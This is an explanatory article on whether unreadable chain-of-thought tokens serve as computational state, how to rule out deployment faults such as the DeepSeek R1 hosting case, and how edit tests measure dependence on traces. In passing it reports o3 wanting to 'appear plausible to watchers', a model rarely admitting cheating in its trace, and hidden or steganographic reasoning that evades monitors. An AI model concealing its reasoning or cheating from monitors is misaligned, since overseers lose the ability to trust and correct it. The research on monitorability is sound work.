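# Unreadable reasoning tokens in language models: whether they work as computational state, and how to decode them

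## How reasoning tokens carry a computation from one step to the next

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, generate text one small piece, or token, at a time. Many now write out their reasoning before they answer, because this makes them much better at mathematics, programming and other problems that take many steps. The reasoning usually reads like ordinary prose, but sometimes it is shorthand, a mixture of languages, familiar words in places where they make no sense, or apparent gibberish, and the model still answers correctly. To tell whether the model is computing with these odd tokens or they play no part in the answer, we need to know something about what passes from one step of generation to the next.

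### One generation step

A token is a small piece of text, which can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, a space or a fragment of a few bytes. Every model picks its tokens from a fixed list called its vocabulary. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) reports a vocabulary of 50,257 entries for GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, and 151,936 for Qwen3-0.6B, a more recent small model from Alibaba.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are neural networks built as a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, then passes these lists through the layers, each of which adds something to them. The numbers at a given layer and token position are the model's activations. GPT-2-small has 12 layers and 768 numbers per position, Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers and 1,024 numbers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers and 7,168 numbers, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

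Each layer transforms the numbers at each position separately. It also uses attention, which matters more here, to copy information from earlier token positions into the current one. For every position, the layer computes a "key", which works like a label, and a "value", which is the information to be copied. It also computes a "query" for the current position, and the better the query matches an earlier position's key, the more of that position's value it copies. Attention in these models can't use later positions, so later tokens can't change the activations at earlier ones.

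After the last layer, the model uses only the list of numbers at the last position. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial for non-specialists, describes the rest of the generation step. The model compares that list with a stored vector for every vocabulary entry, turns the resulting scores into probabilities, and picks one token, either the most likely one or one sampled from those probabilities. The software then appends the new token to the input, and the next step begins.

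When the model selects a word, whatever else its final activation vector represented is lost, according to *The Weight of Silence* (2026). The vector may have represented two continuations as almost equally promising, but only one word is added to the text. Some experimental designs avoid this loss. One method, Coconut, feeds the whole vector back in as the next input instead of selecting a word. What follows concerns the standard transformer, and most of it does not apply to models of that kind.

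### Why only the tokens have to persist

Reasoning tokens are the tokens a model generates before its final answer, and a trace is the full sequence of them for one problem. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens from the reasoning text, which is the same tokens read with their ordinary English meaning. Most mistakes about unreadable traces come from confusing the two.

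Their account of generation fits on two lines:

S(0) = the user's input

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

M is one complete run of the model, and ⊕ means "append". At step k the model takes the sequence so far, S(k), and produces one token. S(k) plus that token is the input to step k+1. When the model samples its token at random, Levy and colleagues count the random seed as part of the call, so M always gives the same output for the same input.

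In the formula, the inputs to step k+1 do not include the activations from step k. The model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) are identical at every step, so they cannot record how far the model has got with this particular problem. That information has to come from the token sequence. In computing, state is the information a process needs in order to continue from where it is. Levy and colleagues propose that reasoning tokens are state in this sense, and they call their framework State over Tokens.

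Reprocessing the whole sequence for every new token would be wasteful, so in practice the software stores the keys and values from earlier positions in a key-value cache. For Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model, the cache takes 136 kilobytes per token, while the token's number in the vocabulary takes two or three bytes. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a general framework for models that reason in activations, and it treats the cache as the transformer's "hidden state". The cache can therefore seem to be the model's real memory, and the tokens a by-product.

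But the model can recompute everything in the cache from the tokens. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models generate 30 tokens twice, once with the cache and once by reprocessing the entire sequence at every step, always choosing the most likely token. Each model produced identical output both ways, but took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache. The models were small (135 million to 4 billion parameters) and the outputs short, but size should not matter because the result follows from how the keys and values are defined. In a related test, the researchers rebuilt Gemma's cache from saved activations but ignored that most of its layers attend only to a recent window of text, and its accuracy on a common-sense benchmark fell from 49.2% to 25.0%. Rerunning the full token sequence, which is the case the formula describes, still reproduced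 Gemma's output exactly.

Rounding differences can slightly shift the probabilities even for an identical prompt, because commercial servers group requests together and use different numerical routines from one moment to the next, as Hydari and Iqbal point out. These shifts matter when reproducing a trace, but they are noise and don't give the model a second place to store its results.

### What writing a token adds

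The objection about the cache is partly right. Through attention, later positions read the activations at earlier positions, and those activations can include results that the tokens determine but don't show. This raises the question of why a model would need to write anything down if later steps can look up the earlier working.

The answer is depth. Activations at one layer are visible only to the layers above. Suppose Qwen3-0.6B, with its 28 layers, works out an intermediate result at layer 20. A later position can pick that result up through attention at layer 21 at the earliest, which leaves eight layers in which to do anything with it. If the model instead writes the result as a token, it re-enters at the bottom of the stack with all 28 layers still ahead. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, put the general rule this way: within one run, information travels at most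 as many steps as there are layers, and a longer input widens the computation without deepening it. Only generating a token and feeding it back adds depth. (Extra tokens with no content of their own, such as a row of dots, can still help on some problems, because they add width.)

One task from the same paper is to compute the net effect of a long list of rearrangements of five objects, applied in order. A model that writes the running result after each item needs only a small, fixed amount of work per step, however long the list. He and colleagues trained small transformers to do this, and the models solved every length tested, up to 128 items. When the written results were erased at test time, the same models fell to chance. Models that had never learned to write running results handled short lists but failed when the list was too long for their depth.

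They also prove more generally that if a trace is replaced with anything that does not depend on its content, accuracy can be no higher than the best a fixed-depth computation could reach on that task. The proof covers any transformer, however it was trained, and does not assume that a person can read the trace. The theorem is less useful for a single real problem, because nobody knows that limit for most real tasks, and it predicts no loss of accuracy where one run of the model is enough.

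Older theory also suggests that generated tokens can carry a computation from one step to the next. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), generated tokens enlarge the range of problems a transformer can solve, and researchers usually prove this by constructing a transformer that imitates a simple computer and uses its tokens to record the computer's state and the contents of its memory tape. These proofs show that such a transformer exists, but not whether training ever produces one.

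### The whiteboard and the Catalan numbers

Levy and colleagues explain their view with an analogy in which you are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, your memory resets to what it was when you walked in. In each interval you can read the board, think, and add a single word. You continue until you have written the solution.

You would probably write intermediate results on the board. You might do several sums in your head and record only the last, or use abbreviations and private symbols, since only you need to understand them ten seconds later. In Levy and colleagues' plain-language version of the paper, an onlooker sees the word "CHECK" on the board and takes it as an instruction to check the previous step, when it actually marks the place to resume. That version also corrects a weakness in the analogy, since a transformer does more than glance at the board. At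 each step, it processes the text again from the first word and repeats exactly the computation that accompanied each word. A cache gives the same result without redoing that work.

The second illustration is arithmetical. The Catalan numbers are a sequence that turns up in counting problems, and each one comes from all those before it. The first is 1. To get the next, pair the list so far with its own reverse, multiply each pair and add up the products. Imagine a simple function in place of the language model, which takes the list so far and appends one number. Asked for the sixth Catalan number, it produces

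1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42

The function uses each entry to compute the later ones. The last step, for instance, computes 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. If the earlier entries weren't stored in the list, the function would have to recompute them.

Levy and colleagues use the example to argue against the beliefs that reasoning text is complete and that it shows which method produced it. The list omits the five products that add up to 42 and the rule for combining them. A different function could compute two numbers per call and write only the second, leaving out half the sequence. (The paper prints this variant's values as 1, 2, 5, but its rule would give 1, 5, 42.) The list also does not show which method produced it, because a direct formula for the Catalan numbers, which uses factorials and ignores the earlier entries, would give the same six numbers.

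The other belief is that the symbols mean the same to the model as to the reader. Consider

11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52

These are the same six numbers with 10 added to each. A function can subtract 10 from every entry it reads, compute as before, and add 10 before writing the result. If it also subtracts 10 at the end, it will report 42 as reliably as the plain version. Someone who reads the numbers as written will see a sequence that follows no familiar rule and ends in the wrong answer.

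This shows that a trace can work as state under a private code, but it is not evidence that language models use one. Levy and colleagues think real encodings are likely to be "far more intricate" than adding 10, because in experiments models passed on traits through data that looked unrelated to those traits. They also give a reason to expect that models don't use a private code. Models learn from enormous amounts of human text, in which the ordinary meaning of words affects what is likely to come next, so a private code would go against what they learned or require extra computation. The framework is compatible with either outcome.

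### How much a token can hold

One token from a vocabulary of 128,000 entries can carry at most about 17 bits, since 2 to the power of 17 is about 131,000. More generally, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) state in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* that N tokens carry at most N × log2(V) bits, where V is the size of the vocabulary. Doubling the vocabulary therefore adds only one bit per token.

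Activations have far more storage capacity than tokens. Zhu, Peng and colleagues compare about 15 bits for a token with 40,960 bits for a vector of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each, a ratio of roughly 2,700. By the same calculation, one of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's vectors takes up 114,688 bits, and a model would need a trace of more than 6,700 tokens to match it. These are storage sizes, and nobody has shown that a model uses anything close to all of that space. Chen and colleagues make a similar comparison but count only the bits per number that survive noise. They also warn that activations may carry spurious information along with useful information.

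Whether a trace has enough capacity also depends on what it has to carry. In the rearrangement task, the running result is one of the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, which takes under six bits. With a suitable code, a model could fit any five-digit number in one token. Capacity also grows quickly with length. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different sequences of only 20 tokens. A trace can therefore pass on a partial sum easily, though it can copy out little of the contents of a model's activations.

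Most tokens fall far below the limit. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of each token choice, meaning how uncertain it was, over more than a million tokens as Qwen3-8B worked through competition mathematics. About half the tokens had entropy below 0.01, so they were almost certain before the model produced them. Only 20% were above 0.672, which is just under one bit even if the entropy is in nats, the larger unit based on natural logarithms. The uncertain choices tended to be words like "wait", "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning could branch, while word endings and pieces of formulas were nearly certain.

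### Nothing new, and still worth writing

If a model always picks the most likely token, each choice has zero entropy. The token is M(S(k)), a fixed function of the existing sequence, so it adds no information in Shannon's sense. For example, the question already implies the sixth Catalan number. Taken literally, this would make the whole trace redundant.

Shannon's measure of information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the problem with intercepted encrypted messages, which carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans by Shannon's measure but are useless until someone decrypts them. The theory therefore measures information relative to what a given reader can compute, and by that measure computation can "create usable information". *Information, Processes and Games* (2016) had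 argued similarly, in more philosophical terms, that information can increase in a computation, relative to whoever uses the result.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that applied a simple updating rule 48 times to rows of 64 cells, each on or off. The starting row completely determines the final row. But for one of the rules tested, known as rule 30, language models trained to predict the final row from the starting row made no progress. Given the starting row, the final row contains no new information in Shannon's sense, but it does for a model with limited computation.

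Each generation step has a fixed number of layers and cannot run longer on a hard token. If an earlier step has already written an intermediate result, such as 14, a later step can look it up and use its layers for the next sum instead of recomputing it. When the recomputation would not fit into a single step, the model would have to guess without that token.

A token sampled at random adds some information in Shannon's sense, because it records the outcome of the draw. If the model picks one of two possible approaches by chance, the token is the only record of that choice, since later steps cannot recover it from the question.

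### Used, dependable, decodable, faithful

The architecture requires only the tokens to persist from one step to the next, but the answer may not depend on the tokens in a particular trace. A model might solve an easy problem in a single forward pass, still generate two hundred reasoning tokens, and then give the answer it would have given without them. The usual way to test for this is to change the tokens and see whether the answer changes.

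Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, changed intermediate values in the working of a small model they had trained on long multiplication. In one problem, 8493 × 7, they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, and the model wrote 59471 instead of the correct 59451. That is the result a carry of 4 would produce, so the model was using the digit. But when the multiplier was 1, the model often copied the other number and ignored the changed carry. The model therefore used some values in the trace and not others, and the text did not show which. In a separate run, Zhu and colleagues trained the model on working that contained only numbers and symbols. The working was no longer readable as prose, but accuracy did not fall.

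A model can use its reasoning trace to store state even if the trace is unreliable. State is reliable when later steps read it back correctly often enough for the whole computation to succeed, so longer computations need higher accuracy at each step. A private notation that works for three steps may fail over three hundred. For example, if each of 100 steps has to recover a stored value and does so correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, the whole chain is correct about 37% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it is correct about 90% of the time.

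Decoding is a separate problem. From here on, a trace is unreadable when its ordinary meaning does not tell a competent reader what the model is computing, so unreadability depends on the reader as well as the trace. Unreadable traces include text with no content and encoded reasoning, in which the tokens carry content under a code other than their ordinary meaning. The Catalan list with 10 added to each entry is dependable throughout, even if no one thinks to subtract 10. Failing to find a code is weak evidence that there is none.

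This evidence does not show whether a trace is a faithful explanation, meaning a text that correctly reports the computation that caused the answer. Someone who works out the code behind 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 knows what the function stored, but not whether it multiplied earlier entries together or used the factorial formula. Readable traces have the same limitation, because a model can write a valid derivation in clear English and reach its answer by some other route. Levy and colleagues say without qualification that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation, which is a slightly stronger claim than the studies they cite support. Those studies found that models sometimes leave out factors that swayed the answer, and sometimes answer correctly after irrelevant text. The reasoning text therefore cannot be trusted as a report without a check, but the studies do not show that it is always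 false, so it remains possible that a trace could serve as both working state and an accurate report.

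## Checking that a trace is unreadable, and why

A trace can look like nonsense for reasons unrelated to how the model reasons. A badly configured server can scramble the text, and an automatic grader can mistake difficult chemistry for gibberish. Both problems affected the best-known study of unreadable traces, so it is worth ruling them out before asking what the tokens do.

### Kinds of unreadable trace

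Traces that mix languages are often the easiest to deal with. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from a Chinese company, reasons mainly in English on logic puzzles but sometimes writes 至少 ("at least") in the middle of a sentence, which a bilingual reader would barely notice. Readers can usually work out shorthand too. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the same model gradually drops verbs and spaces, and shortens "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs".

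Ordinary words in odd places cause more trouble, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is the standard example. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025; "chain of thought" is the usual name for a trace) quotes o3 as wanting to "appear plausible to watchers", apparently meaning whoever might be checking its work. That phrase is easier to understand than "let's inspect vantage of conversation, myself as ChatGPT, with tools", which comes from a trace that the host reads aloud in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Bronson Schoen of the safety lab Apollo Research. GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, wrote "Now we also must ensure marinade" in the middle of a coding task. Evaluators saw "marinade" many times in its traces and could not work out what it meant. Schoen adds that, from GPT-5 onwards, some sentences end in an empty pair of quotation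 marks.

Some traces get stuck in loops. In one that 1a3orn quotes, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", then continues in fairly normal English. A commenter on 1a3orn's essay says GPT-5's traces also contain long runs of dots, nearly always in blocks of 16.

The least readable text looks random. A trace from R1, DeepSeek's first widely used reasoning model, includes "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one".

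All of these are visibly odd. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy of ways models might reason without it being visible, classes them as "linguistic drift", separate from steganography. A readability check will not catch steganography, because the trace looks readable but carries a hidden message.

### How often the odd words make sense

Schoen has read many of OpenAI's unpublished traces and estimates, from impression rather than measurement, that words such as "illusions" and "vantage" appear in ways that "a third of the time make a lot of sense", while the other two thirds mostly do not. Schoen also points out that the uses that make sense are the ones closest to normal English, which are the easiest for a reader to recognise. The estimate therefore reflects how much a practised reader can follow, and the other two thirds could still contain information.

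Apollo's researchers first hoped to write a dictionary of the words, but the meanings depended too much on context. "Disclaim illusions" sometimes seemed more coherent than "illusions" alone. In more recent traces, "gloom" means having no solution, and "mania" seems to mean the opposite.

Meanings also change during training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracked several terms through one stage of o3's training. The model rarely used "watchers" or "scoreboard" at first, but later used them more, and more often to refer to something outside the scenario that might be monitoring or scoring it. A glossary made for one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next.

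Familiar names can mislead too. In these tests the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Redwood Research is a real AI safety organisation, but the model seems to use its name for almost anything to do with deception, evaluation or AI safety. A reader who took the name literally would conclude that the model had wrongly identified its tester, when it may only have recognised that it was in a test.

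### The DeepSeek R1 case

Jose (2025) examined 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. The traces of R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often contained nonsense phrases, random words and non-English characters, but the models' final answers were coherent. Claude's traces were more readable. Larger models tended to produce less readable traces than smaller ones trained in the same way, and traces became less readable as questions got harder.

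The R1 test used the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, with the multiple-choice options removed. R1 answered each question three times. GPT-4o scored every trace for illegibility, with higher scores for less readable text, and R1 averaged 4.30. In a separate experiment, Jose cut traces off at a legibility threshold and had models answer from the readable part alone. Accuracy fell by 53%. This suggested that the unreadable part was helping, although cutting a trace short also leaves the model fewer steps for computation.

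The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist had used R1 a lot and found its traces fluent even on hard questions. The examples in the study instead looked like what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", text close to a random selection of tokens from the vocabulary. Badly configured servers often cause R1 to produce it, sometimes in the final answer as well as the trace.

Jose ran R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies hosting open models. Every request in the main R1 experiment went to one company, Targon. Jose remembered seeing readable traces from some other hosts, but those hosts were marked as serving a quantised model, whose weights are stored at lower precision to save memory. This made the readable traces seem suspect, rather than the unreadable ones.

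*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (nostalgebraist, 2026) reran the same code on the same questions with a different host. Only Novita and Azure still offered R1 on OpenRouter. Azure often returned empty answers, apparently because the model ran out of tokens while still reasoning, so the final comparison used only Novita. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, Targon and Novita served R1 at the same reduced, 8-bit precision.

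| | Targon (original) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

(The original paper put 29.4% of traces above 7, but nostalgebraist could not reproduce that figure from the published data.)

No trace from Novita scored above 5. The accuracy figures help show which host was faulty, even without knowing what each host quantised. The gap in correct answers is weak evidence by itself, because with about 300 answers per host, 3.9 percentage points is roughly one standard error if the answers are independent. The gap in incorrect answers is about three standard errors.

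Targon did worst where its traces were least readable. On questions whose original traces averaged 7 or more, 78% of its answers were wrong, against 48% of Novita's. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Targon, because it selects questions on which that run went badly, and a second run would probably have done better on them. The overall results still point to a fault at Targon, but they cannot prove it, because DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service and there is no official version to compare against.

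Jose found this convincing and wrote in a reply to the rerun that bad deployments had contaminated the results, that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, and that the right approach would have been to run capability tests on each host instead of trusting OpenRouter's labels. The grader had also given some traces inflated scores for being hard to follow, but Jose considered this a smaller problem.

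Jose still thinks some of the results are interesting, including the evidence that models benefit somewhat from unreadable reasoning, and suspects that the results for Alibaba's models depend less on the host. Jose argued that the rerun's accuracy figures do not show the gibberish to be useless, because unreadable reasoning could help a model even if it is worse than the readable reasoning the model might have produced instead. nostalgebraist agreed, and had not tested whether R1 would have done just as well by stopping when the gibberish began. In another of the paper's experiments, with 100 samples for each of 100 questions, readability and correctness had very little overall correlation.

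I would not use the R1 figures as evidence about how R1 reasons. The 53% drop needs to be measured again on a deployment that has first passed a capability test.

### Ruling out a fault

The R1 case suggests a procedure for anyone who has a strange trace:

1. Make sure you have the trace itself. Many commercial services show only a summary written by another model, and Schoen describes summaries that turned a model's complaints about a task into enthusiasm. If parts of the text are blank, look up the token numbers, since the display may be hiding characters.

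2. Benchmark the deployment. Run a test for which the developer has published a score, with the developer's settings, and look for empty answers and for nonsense in the final answers. Coherent final answers do not clear the host, because Jose's R1 traces were followed by coherent answers too. Small tests miss small faults: to detect a gap of four percentage points at two standard errors takes about 1,200 answers per host.

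3. Compare hosts. Send the same prompts to at least two, or run the weights yourself, and keep the temperature (the setting that controls how random the token choices are) the same. Jose noticed that a low temperature reduces illegible text, so a difference in settings can look like a difference between models.

4. Sample repeatedly. If one trace in five is gibberish, three samples will miss the problem about half the time, while 20 will miss it about 1% of the time. Repetition also shows whether the same odd words come back, as "vantage" does in o3, or whether the text is different nonsense each time.

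5. Calibrate the grader before using its scores.

Outsiders cannot compare a closed model such as o3 across hosts. But OpenAI and Apollo studied o3 at several points in its training and saw its vocabulary change gradually, which a badly configured server would not explain. The fault in the R1 study is therefore not a reason to dismiss the o3 traces.

The last step needs the most care. GPT-4o gave its highest score in the rerun, a 5, to three traces, and commented on their convoluted chemical names, repetition and SMILES, a compact notation for molecules. Those traces were hard to follow but not meaningless. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes trouble reproducing illegible traces in open models and the limits of using AI judges to detect them. Different graders can disagree about the same trace, and a grader may mark down Chinese words that make sense in context. Trace length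 can also skew comparisons. QwQ was more often correct when it answered from traces that GPT-4o had rated less readable, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length.

One way to calibrate a grader is to test it on texts that you know make sense, such as ordinary reasoning, dense but correct expert notes, and a sensible trace that switches languages, along with a trace whose words have been shuffled. If the expert notes and the shuffled text get similar scores, the grader is measuring difficulty. It also helps to ask separately how hard a text is to follow and whether it makes sense at all. To answer the second question, two specialists can each restate a passage in their own words without conferring. If their versions agree, the passage probably has an ordinary meaning, even if it looks garbled.

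*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* instead tests whether weaker models can use a stronger model's trace. This matters because developers may use cheap, weak models to monitor strong ones. The test doesn't rely on a grader's opinion, but a trace that helps another model may not make sense to a person, and vice versa.

### Where unreadable text comes from

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes everything it wrote in the successful attempts a little more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing directly rewards readable English. 1a3orn lists six ways strange text could result, and several could operate together.

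| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Compression into a more efficient language | Removing the odd words greatly reduces accuracy, and their frequencies follow the same statistical pattern as words in human languages |
| Leftovers of training that do no work | Removing them costs little or nothing |
| Filler that helps the model escape a rut | The odd text comes in large blocks, and removing it does some harm |
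| Deliberate concealment | There is more odd text when a person might be checking |
| Drift without pressure towards English | Penalising the odd language costs no accuracy |
| Clashing habits | Odd text appears on unusual questions, with no great increase during training |

The evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that o3 uses odd words to hide its reasoning. "Marinade" appears 8,344 times as often in o3's traces as in ordinary human text when the model answers science questions, and 6,943 times as often in alignment tests, where it would have more reason to hide something. Clashing habits can't be the main cause, because Schoen reports that the odd vocabulary increased greatly during training.

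Compression explains some of the shorthand in unreadable traces, since developers often penalise long traces. DeepSeek-V3.2, which was trained with a length penalty, uses fewer words like "is" and "are" as a trace goes on. But its abbreviations don't reliably save tokens. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and one passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 written out. The model seems to be imitating the way people write hurried notes. Some of the Chinese in such traces contains the kind of mistake people make when typing by sound, such as 也不知到 for 也不知道.

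Compression explains o3's traces even less well. A model under pressure to be brief would not write "disclaim" ten times in a row. Schoen also notes that reasoning models often copy out the whole question, even though it is already in the prompt. Schoen thinks they have tokens to spare, and that their language drifts because nothing keeps it close to standard English.

Performance dropped slightly, though, when DeepSeek added a reward for keeping R1 to one language. Correcting pure drift shouldn't lower performance, so the drop suggests that mixing languages helped a little, or that the extra reward interfered with the main one.

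The leftovers explanation relies on how crudely this training assigns credit. If the model reasons well, then repeats a word by mistake, and still gets the right answer, training reinforces the repetition along with the reasoning. Meta has reported something like this for its coding model, CWM, in a passage that Schoen quotes in a comment on 1a3orn's essay. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer at first, but it could increase later "when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced". Jose also favoured a version of this explanation before the R1 results came into question, but added that the tokens might still be slightly useful because each one gives the model another run.

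More than one of these explanations may apply to the same word. Schoen's best guess is that training makes certain words common for no good reason, and that the model then sometimes learns to use them for something. Loops may have a different origin from the vocabulary. In o3 traces from before safety training, the strange terms are already common, but runs such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" are much rarer. The result of testing a loop therefore may not hold for every "vantage" in the same trace. Testing most of the predictions in the table requires removing or replacing the odd words, which few people have tried on o3 because its full traces are not public.

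Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning produces unreadable text by default. Traces from Claude and most other developers' models are much closer to ordinary English than o3's. Some researchers think this shows that o3's dialect was an accident of one company's training. Schoen suspects that other companies have pushed their models towards readable traces, directly or as a side effect. Anthropic rewarded or penalised the content of traces in some earlier Claude models, and later ones learned from those models' traces, so researchers cannot settle the question from Claude's traces. Outsiders do not know what training most other models' traces received.

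### Newer models

System cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's testing, seldom measure readability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, is an exception. Apollo found that 0.55% of this coding model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, more than thirty times the rate for GPT-5 (0.016%) or a version of GPT-5.2 (0.012%). The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, and they were more common when the reasoning had degraded into loops. Most of this is therefore mixed language that a translator could recover. OpenAI has since released several models, and the figure may not apply to its current ones.

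For later models the evidence is more anecdotal. Schoen mentions complaints that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable start using their own terminology during long tasks. Schoen worries more about traces that read very well, because a developer may have trained the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. Schoen says that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Fable was the least likely of the models to mention in its trace that it was cheating.

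## Testing whether the answer depends on the tokens

If the model did produce the odd text itself, the next step is to test whether its answer depends on that text. The usual method is to edit the trace, have the model answer from the edited trace, and check whether the answer changes.

Most of today's edits to reasoning traces come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, nearly all at Anthropic, gave eight multiple-choice tests to a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and cut its traces short, added mistakes to them, replaced them with dots or reworded them. The traces averaged only four sentences, so the results may not apply to current reasoning models, which write far more. Researchers have since repeated the tests on newer models and added other edits.

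| Edit | What it removes | What it leaves | If accuracy drops | If accuracy holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the trace early | Everything after the cut, and the steps spent writing it | Everything before the cut | The model needed the later content or the extra steps | The later part made no difference |
| Delete a span | The span and its steps | The rest of the trace | The span held something the rest lacks | The span did nothing, or other parts repeat it |
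| Filler of equal length | All content | The number of steps | Content mattered | Extra steps are enough, or the model needed no trace |
| Paraphrase | Exact wording | Ordinary meaning, if the paraphraser understood it | Wording mattered, or the paraphrase lost something | Ordinary meaning is enough |
| Shuffle | Order | The same words or lines | Order mattered | The model can find what it needs anywhere in the trace |
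| Insert an error | The correctness of one step | Length, style and the other steps | The model read that step | The model ignored the error or repaired it |
| Swap in a trace from another problem | All content about this problem | Length and fluent reasoning style | Content about this problem mattered | Any trace of that length would do, or none |

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly with its full trace, 57% with filler of the same length, and 55% with no trace. The full trace raises accuracy by 25 percentage points. The extra steps account for about 2 of those points, and the other 23 depend on which tokens the trace contains.

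Now a second model rewords the trace. If accuracy is 78%, the new wording keeps 23 of the 25 points, so nearly all the benefit comes from the text's ordinary meaning. If accuracy is 56%, the reworded trace helps no more than filler. That suggests the benefit depends on the exact wording, as it would if the model were using a private code.

A bad paraphrase would also give 56%. This is a serious problem with unreadable traces, because a paraphraser can't reliably preserve a meaning it doesn't understand. Given GPT-5's "marinade", it will probably delete the word or guess its meaning. A safer test is to replace each odd word with the same new word throughout one copy of the trace, and with a different new word at each occurrence in another copy. If only the inconsistent version lowers accuracy, the model is probably using the pattern in which the words recur. If both versions lower it, the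 particular words may matter.

With 400 questions, 55%, 56% and 57% would be indistinguishable, while 56% and 78% would be clearly different.

The model's score without a trace also matters, because it shows how much the trace improves accuracy. Lanham and colleagues' model scored 96% on the easier of two school science tests with or without a trace, so there was almost no benefit for an edit to remove. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the trace raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. But accuracy alone can miss dependence on the trace. On LogiQA, a logic test, the trace added only one point, yet cutting it short changed the model's answers more than on any other test except AQuA, because the trace was correcting some answers and spoiling others. It is therefore worth recording both the overall score and whether each answer changes.

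### Forced answers and free answers

A reasoning model that receives a damaged trace may reason again from scratch. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems. With no trace, DeepSeek-V3.1 got 46% right when it could write freely and 0% when it had to continue from the words "Thus, the answer is". With the full trace, the two methods gave almost the same score. A test that lets the model write freely therefore measures both its use of the trace and its ability to solve the problem without it.

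Each benchmark needs its own no-trace baseline, because a model forced to answer without a trace can still get some questions right. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 47% without a trace on GPQA Diamond, the science test used in the R1 study, here with its four answer options restored.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, deliberately let models continue. They took maths, science and logic problems that all nine of their reasoning models could solve, edited each trace at one of five points, and sampled eight continuations. In most settings nearly all problems still had a majority of correct answers. This was true even when random characters made up a third of the edited step. In one case the researchers replaced a step in a problem about a two-digit number with a paragraph on slavery. The model remarked that the text was about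 the Civil War and went back to the problem.

These results show that models can recover from damage, which doesn't mean they weren't using the damaged text. Recovery takes extra tokens. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the rest of the trace by more than 50% on average in every model. So if a model may continue after an edit, a report of unchanged accuracy should also include how many tokens the model took to reach its answer.

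### Cutting and deleting

Lanham and colleagues cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. On the three tests where traces mattered least, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on AQuA. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one, probably because the larger model could already answer more of the questions directly. Dependence on the trace therefore varies with the model and the questions, and results on easy questions are weak evidence about hard ones.

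Early stopping removes content and computation together, as it did in the R1 study. Another problem is that traces usually state the answer well before they end. In one trace that Chen and colleagues print, the model works out that 21 + 49 = 70 and then writes "70" six more times, so a cut anywhere after the first "70" only tests whether the model can copy the answer.

Masking every occurrence of the correct answer in the trace lowered the AIME score of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B from 91.3% to 73.3%. This still leaves expressions like "21 + 49" visible, so the model may have needed only one addition to get the answer. A test of whether the trace carries a computation has to edit the trace before the answer, or anything one step away from it, first appears.

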